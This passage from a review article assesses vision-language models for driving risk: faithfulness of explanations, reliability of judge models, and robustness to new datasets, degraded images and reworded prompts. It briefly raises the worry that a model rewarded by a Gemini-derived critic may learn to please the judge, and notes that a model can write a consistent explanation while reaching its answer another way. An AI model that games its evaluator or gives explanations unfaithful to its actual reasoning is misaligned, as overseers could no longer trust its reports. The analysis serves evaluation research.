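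### What happens when researchers change the scene

In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that the model had named as important. The new reasoning never referred to the erased object as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning.

Even with unedited images, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its text, left or right, in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Part of this difference may come from the measure, because if Alpamayo moves slightly left within a lane that bends right, its path can still end on the right. AutoVLA also receives a navigation instruction, so its text and path may agree because both follow that instruction.

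Foutter and colleagues did the reverse, using an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of scenes and changed its path appropriately in 15.4%, but did both consistently in only 4.6%. Their own model, which they had trained to keep its reasoning consistent, did so in 7.6%. The gain, which they describe as 1.6-fold, is only two scenes (five instead of three). Both models did badly, although neither had trained on generated images.

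None of these experiments compares a prompted model's faithfulness before and after training on written reasons. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) does, though for persuasive images rather than driving. Averaged over four models, training on written reasons raised the share of reasons grounded in the image from 61.5% to 79.3%, and the consistency between reasons and answers from 90.3% to 99.1%. But sensitivity to changes in the relevant visual evidence fell from 75.1% to 65.7%, meaning the trained models' answers depended less on the evidence they cited. PR-Reasoner's training could have the same side effect. Erasing the precursor from its test frames would test this directly.

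### Can another model judge the explanation?

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so most of these studies use another model as the judge. Its reliability depends on the question. Nguyen and colleagues had three language models extract simple facts, such as the action stated in the text. On 200 samples, the models' majority vote agreed almost perfectly with human labels (kappa above 0.94).

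Judging whether one statement supports another is harder. Foutter and colleagues compared how Gemini 3.1 Pro and four people judged 100 explanations on five consistency checks. Gemini agreed with the human majority in 87% to 95% of cases, with kappas from 0.52 to 0.83. On most checks, it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other.

Classifying errors is even harder. *Drive-P2D* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this, and it matched the human labels exactly in 65% of 180 cases and was entirely wrong in 23%. GPT-4.1, without such training, matched them exactly in 48%.

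A judge model can also give high scores for the wrong reasons. In Chahe's experiments, the untrained models had a measured accuracy of zero, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them scores of 0.54 to 0.73, as high as or higher than those of most of the trained models. Either GPT-3.5 Turbo gave high scores to fluent but wrong answers, or the accuracy script rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format.

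The PR-Reasoner scores have a related problem, because Qwen models helped write the references and also judged the answers. Judging bias towards Qwen models is unlikely to explain the gains in risk cognition or action quality, since the InternVL models improved about as much on the first and more on the second. It may have contributed to the gains in avoiding unsupported risks, where the Qwen models improved by about 0.14 on average and the InternVL models by only about 0.04. Training also taught both families to write like the references, and a judge could give higher scores for that similarity even when the content is no better. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the judge's scores.

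The risk is greater when the model that judges the results also shapes the training. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini's labels to train a small critic, then rewarded their driving model when the critic rated its reasoning as consistent. Of this model's outputs, 61.4% were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, while the average path error grew by about 4%. Gemini also scored the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores well.

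As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect judge of consistency couldn't establish faithfulness, because a model can write a consistent explanation and still reach its answer another way. Consistency checks could still catch a model that writes that it will brake and then speeds up, but not one that brakes for a reason missing from its explanation. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to run these checks while the car is driving.

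## Do the results hold for new places, rare hazards and degraded images?

Most of the scores so far come from clear images, and most of the fine-tuned models faced test scenes from the same collections as their training scenes. A system in real use will also meet unfamiliar roads, unusual dangers, dirty lenses and prompts that someone has edited. These are four separate tests, and prompting and fine-tuning haven't had equal treatment in all of them:

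- **New places and datasets.** Researchers have tried untuned models on Bangladeshi roads and fine-tuned models on footage from a new source. One study compares the same model before and after training on new footage.
- **Rare hazards.** Both methods have faced crashes and near-crashes, in one case with the same models before and after training. But the tuned models had trained on the same kinds of event.
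- **Degraded or missing images.** Some of these tests include fine-tuned driving models, but none of those below compares one with its own untuned version.
- **Reworded prompts.** Two studies compare models before and after training when the answer options change order. The test below that rewords questions about road scenes covers only untuned models.

### Untuned models on Bangladeshi roads

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three untuned models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The prompt described the local traffic and listed 12 hazard categories. The models had to detect whether there was a hazard, identify the main one, rate its severity, and classify the risk as immediate or latent (likely to develop later).

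All three were 88.0% to 89.2% accurate at judging whether an image contained a hazard, but always answering "yes" would score 89.0%. The table's last column shows the scores for always answering "rickshaw or easybike" for the category and "latent" for the timing.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
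| Risk timing | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% |
| Severity | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% | – |
| High-severity cases found (of 58) | 3 | 0 | 13 | – |

InternVL3 had the highest severity accuracy but found none of the most dangerous cases. This is possible because accuracy is an average of the recall for each class, weighted by how common the class is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_c (\text{share of class } c) \times (\text{recall for class } c)$$

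High-severity cases made up 11.6% of the images, so missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 11.6 points. If InternVL3 had found half of them and changed no other answer, its accuracy would have risen only from 61.2% to 67.0%.

A common class can also make a model look better than it is. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 426 images (85%) as "rickshaw or easybike", although only 205 images in total belonged to that category. At least 117 of its 191 correct answers had this label. Its macro-F1 over the 12 categories was only 9.9%. Repeating rare cases in training, as Bhat and colleagues did with collisions, might reduce this bias, but this study includes no fine-tuned model.

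Two models with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six untuned models on yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B both answered 66.7% of the questions correctly. PaliGemma was about equally accurate when the correct answer was "yes" (67.8%) and when it was "no" (65.8%), but SmolVLM was right on only 43.8% of the "yes" questions and 85.8% of the "no" questions.

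The very low timing scores in the Bangladeshi test may be due as much to the labels as to the models. Whether a danger is immediate depends on speed, which a single image doesn't show. The annotators labelled most risks latent. The prompt also allowed the answer "both", which was never correct, and MiniCPM gave it for 283 images. One student labelled each image before a review, and Al Maruf and colleagues report no measure of agreement.

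The study also can't show that the Bangladeshi setting caused the difficulty, because the team deliberately chose difficult scenes and didn't run the same prompt on roads elsewhere. They ran Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have lowered the models' scores slightly.

### Training on one source and testing on another

In *DriveMRP*, Hou, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on synthetic dangers helps a model identify real ones. They took scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and computed new paths for the ego vehicle that lead to a collision, hard braking, abnormal acceleration, or leaving the lane or road. The model receives the front camera image with the path drawn on it, plus an overhead view, and has to name the type of risk.

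The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA on 8,000 of the 10,000 scenarios and kept the other 2,000 for testing. They also tested the model on 5,000 segments of real driving, each containing a high-risk event.

| Test set | Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 27.1% | 88.0% |
| Synthetic | Recall | 13.8% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic | F1 | 6.7% | 89.1% |
| Real | Accuracy | 29.4% | 68.5% |
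| Real | Recall | 22.1% | 51.4% |
| Real | F1 | 13.6% | 56.2% |

Training raised accuracy by 61 points on the synthetic scenarios and by 39 on the real ones, so almost two thirds of the gain carried over to real footage. Recall appears to be averaged over the risk types. On real footage it is 17 points below accuracy, which means the tuned model did much worse on some of the less common types.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the category names. Accuracy can't be higher than the sum of the recalls for all types. On the synthetic test, untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 22.34% and an average recall of 1.72%, so the average must cover at least 13 types, far more than the paper describes. The scoring script probably counted invented labels in LLaVA's output as extra types, which would lower its average recall. The untuned Qwen model may have lost points in the same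 way.

The real test set can't measure false alarms, because it has no safe cases. The synthetic data also seem to consist only of dangerous paths, so the model may never have learned to call a path safe. Two models could both score 68.5% on this test even if one raised false alarms on 1% of safe paths and the other on 20%.

Prompting can also do well when there is no labelled real footage to train on. The organisers of a 2026 challenge on surveillance video of accidents provided only synthetic training clips. The winning entry, *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026), used the same VLM in three stages to analyse each clip. The task was only to describe collisions, so the challenge didn't measure false alarms either.

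*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a less successful case of transfer. It introduces DriveBench, a test built from 200 moments in nuScenes, and uses it to compare 12 models. Two of them were fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM on nuScenes and Dolphins on BDD100K. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the answers from 0 to 100. On questions about what the ego vehicle would do next, DriveLM scored 42.8, while Dolphins scored 8.8, below the weakest general-purpose model (13.6).

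This suggests that fine-tuning on one dataset may not help on another, but the comparison is weak. Xie and colleagues didn't test the model Dolphins was built from, so Dolphins may have been poor at such questions before it was fine-tuned on driving data. DriveLM also had an advantage, because the 200 moments come from the training part of its own dataset and it may have been trained on them.

### Crashes and near-crashes

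*Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DVBench, a test built from footage from a large US study of everyday driving. It has 4,000 five-second clips, of which 40% show a crash and 10% a near-crash. The multiple-choice questions range from the weather to who caused a crash.

Zeng and colleagues ask each question several times, moving the correct answer to a different position each time, and count the model as correct only if it is right every time. None of the 14 untuned models reached 40% overall. These scores are better than they sound, because random guessing among four options would succeed only 0.4% of the time under this rule, compared with 25% for a single try. On questions about risks and hazards, the best model, MiniCPM-V, scored 53.4%.

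The team also tried adding explanations of driving terms to the prompt, and then fine-tuned two models on 2,880 questions with their answers. The scores reported before fine-tuning match the scores with the explanations, so the fine-tuned models probably received the explanations too.

| Model | Plain prompt | With explanations | With explanations, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 26.9% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
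| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.6% | 25.1% | 36.0% |

For the 7B model, the better prompt added 14.5 points and training then added 10.9. The 2B model gained nothing from the explanations, which added only 1.8 points on average across all 14 models. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 283 questions. If that is the test size, training gave the 7B model 31 more correct answers and the 2B model 15, and chance could explain part of the 2B model's gain.

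These models were tested on the same kinds of events they were trained on. A harder test would leave one type of hazard out of the training data. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' alert model, which missed most single-vehicle crashes, a type its training descriptions barely covered.

### Degraded and missing images

For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues also tested models on images degraded in 15 ways, including snow, blur and lost frames, and then on black images. The table shows scores for questions about planning a safe action and about the ego vehicle's next move.

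| | Planning: clear → degraded → black | Next move: clear → degraded → black |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 69.5 → 54.1 → not tested |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 → 75.4 → 73.2 | 45.4 → 44.3 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 61.3 → 63.1 → 53.4 | 51.3 → 49.8 → 39.5 |
| DriveLM (tuned) | 68.7 → 67.6 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 40.4 → 27.8 |
| Dolphins (tuned) | 52.9 → 53.8 → 61.0 | 8.8 → 8.3 → 11.9 |

GPT-4o did about as well with black images as with clear ones, so it can't have relied much on the clear ones. When Xie and colleagues counted only correct choices, GPT-4o was right about the next move 25.5% of the time with clear images, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. The models' scores held up better than people's, which dropped by 15 points on degraded images, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is more robust, because it did little better than guessing even with clear images.

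A model can often give a plausible answer without seeing the road, because advice to slow down and keep a safe distance is rarely wrong. Some questions also name the camera and the object's position in the image, which hints at how the object is moving. On three-option questions about such objects, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clear images and 59.5% with all-black images. Qwen2-VL-72B depended far more on the image, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

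Fine-tuning for driving didn't solve this problem. Dolphins scored higher with black images than with clear ones on all four benchmark tasks. DriveLM lost only 3.5 points in planning, but its score for predicting what other road users would do fell from 44.3 to 4.7. Without results for the untuned versions of these models, we can't tell whether training made them more or less dependent on the image.

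Mentioning the degradation in the prompt, for example with "the snowy day", made some models more likely to write that they couldn't determine the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of degradation, by about 4 to 14 points. In a car, "I can't tell" may be the most useful answer to a question about a black image, but a model can score higher by guessing if the test counts that answer as wrong.

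Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested three general-purpose models and two driving models, DriveFusionQA and Alpamayo-1.5. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about objects in nuScenes scenes.

| Model | Clear | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Blurred patches on lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
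| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Glare lowered the general-purpose models' scores the most. The score of DriveFusionQA, which was fine-tuned on driving questions, did not drop, but it was the lowest on clear images, and the model may have relied less on the images. The effect also depends on the questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, where general knowledge helps, no model's accuracy changed by more than about 2 points.

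These errors were hard to detect from the models' confidence. Mammen and colleagues report that the average gap between Qwen3.5's confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 points on clear images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% with glare, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. A system that raised an alarm only when the model was unsure would have missed this drop in accuracy.

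A training-free method that highlights the image regions most relevant to the answer recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5 had lost to glare. But it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 2.4 points under the same glare.

The position of the damage matters too, because glare over a cyclist hides the danger, while the same glare over the sky may be harmless. Mammen and colleagues placed glare at random. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) controls where the damage falls relative to the hazard, but it tests models that plan a path rather than grade risk.

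Gangisetty and colleagues added synthetic fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. Moondream 2B changed its answer in 13.4% of cases and PaliGemma 3B in 39.3%. A higher figure isn't always better, because many questions have the same correct answer in any weather. Even so, Moondream's low figure is consistent with its tendency to answer "yes". It was right on only 36.6% of the questions about clear daytime scenes, where drivers often don't need to take special precautions.

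### Reworded questions and reordered answers

Gangisetty and colleagues also reworded their questions. When the meaning stayed the same, the six models gave consistent answers in 78.5% to 87.1% of cases for weather questions, but only 55.3% to 61.1% for questions about the positions and movements of road users at junctions.

Adding "not" to a question caused more trouble. On the negated weather questions, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.4%, but only 56.8% on the junction questions. Questions in a prompt should therefore be about whether a hazard is present rather than absent. Averaging over several wordings, as in the GPT-4V rating study, won't correct a model that consistently answers as if the word "not" were missing.

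Most of the evidence on fine-tuned models concerns the order of the answer options. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, compared two models before and after training them to describe what a road scene would look like seconds later. They asked each question once, then repeatedly with the options shuffled.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on every try |
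|---|---|---|
| First model, before training | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| First model, after training | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| Second model, before training | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Second model, after training | 62.7% | 52.1% |

Training slightly narrowed the gap between the single-try score and the stricter score, mostly by lowering the single-try score. The gains in the stricter score are under one point on a benchmark of about 2,700 questions, so they could be due to chance.

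Much of the gap in such tests comes from guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Then

$$\text{right on one try} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{right on all four} = k + \frac{1-k}{4^4}$$

In DVBench, MiniCPM-V was right on every try for 29.7% of the questions, which gives a $k$ of about 29.4% and predicts a single-try score of 47.1%, close to the actual 46.0%. The drop from 46.0% to 29.7% therefore shows that the single-try score included many lucky guesses, not that the order of the options confused the model.

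Wording can also matter for models with extensive driving training. *Language2Drive* (2026) tested three such models in a simulator, giving each driving instruction in three wordings. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 16 of the tasks with at least one wording but failed 12 of those 16 with another. SimLingo did the same on 9 of the 15 tasks it completed, and LMDrive on 3 of 17. Each model ran only once per wording, so some of these failures may reflect ordinary variation between runs.
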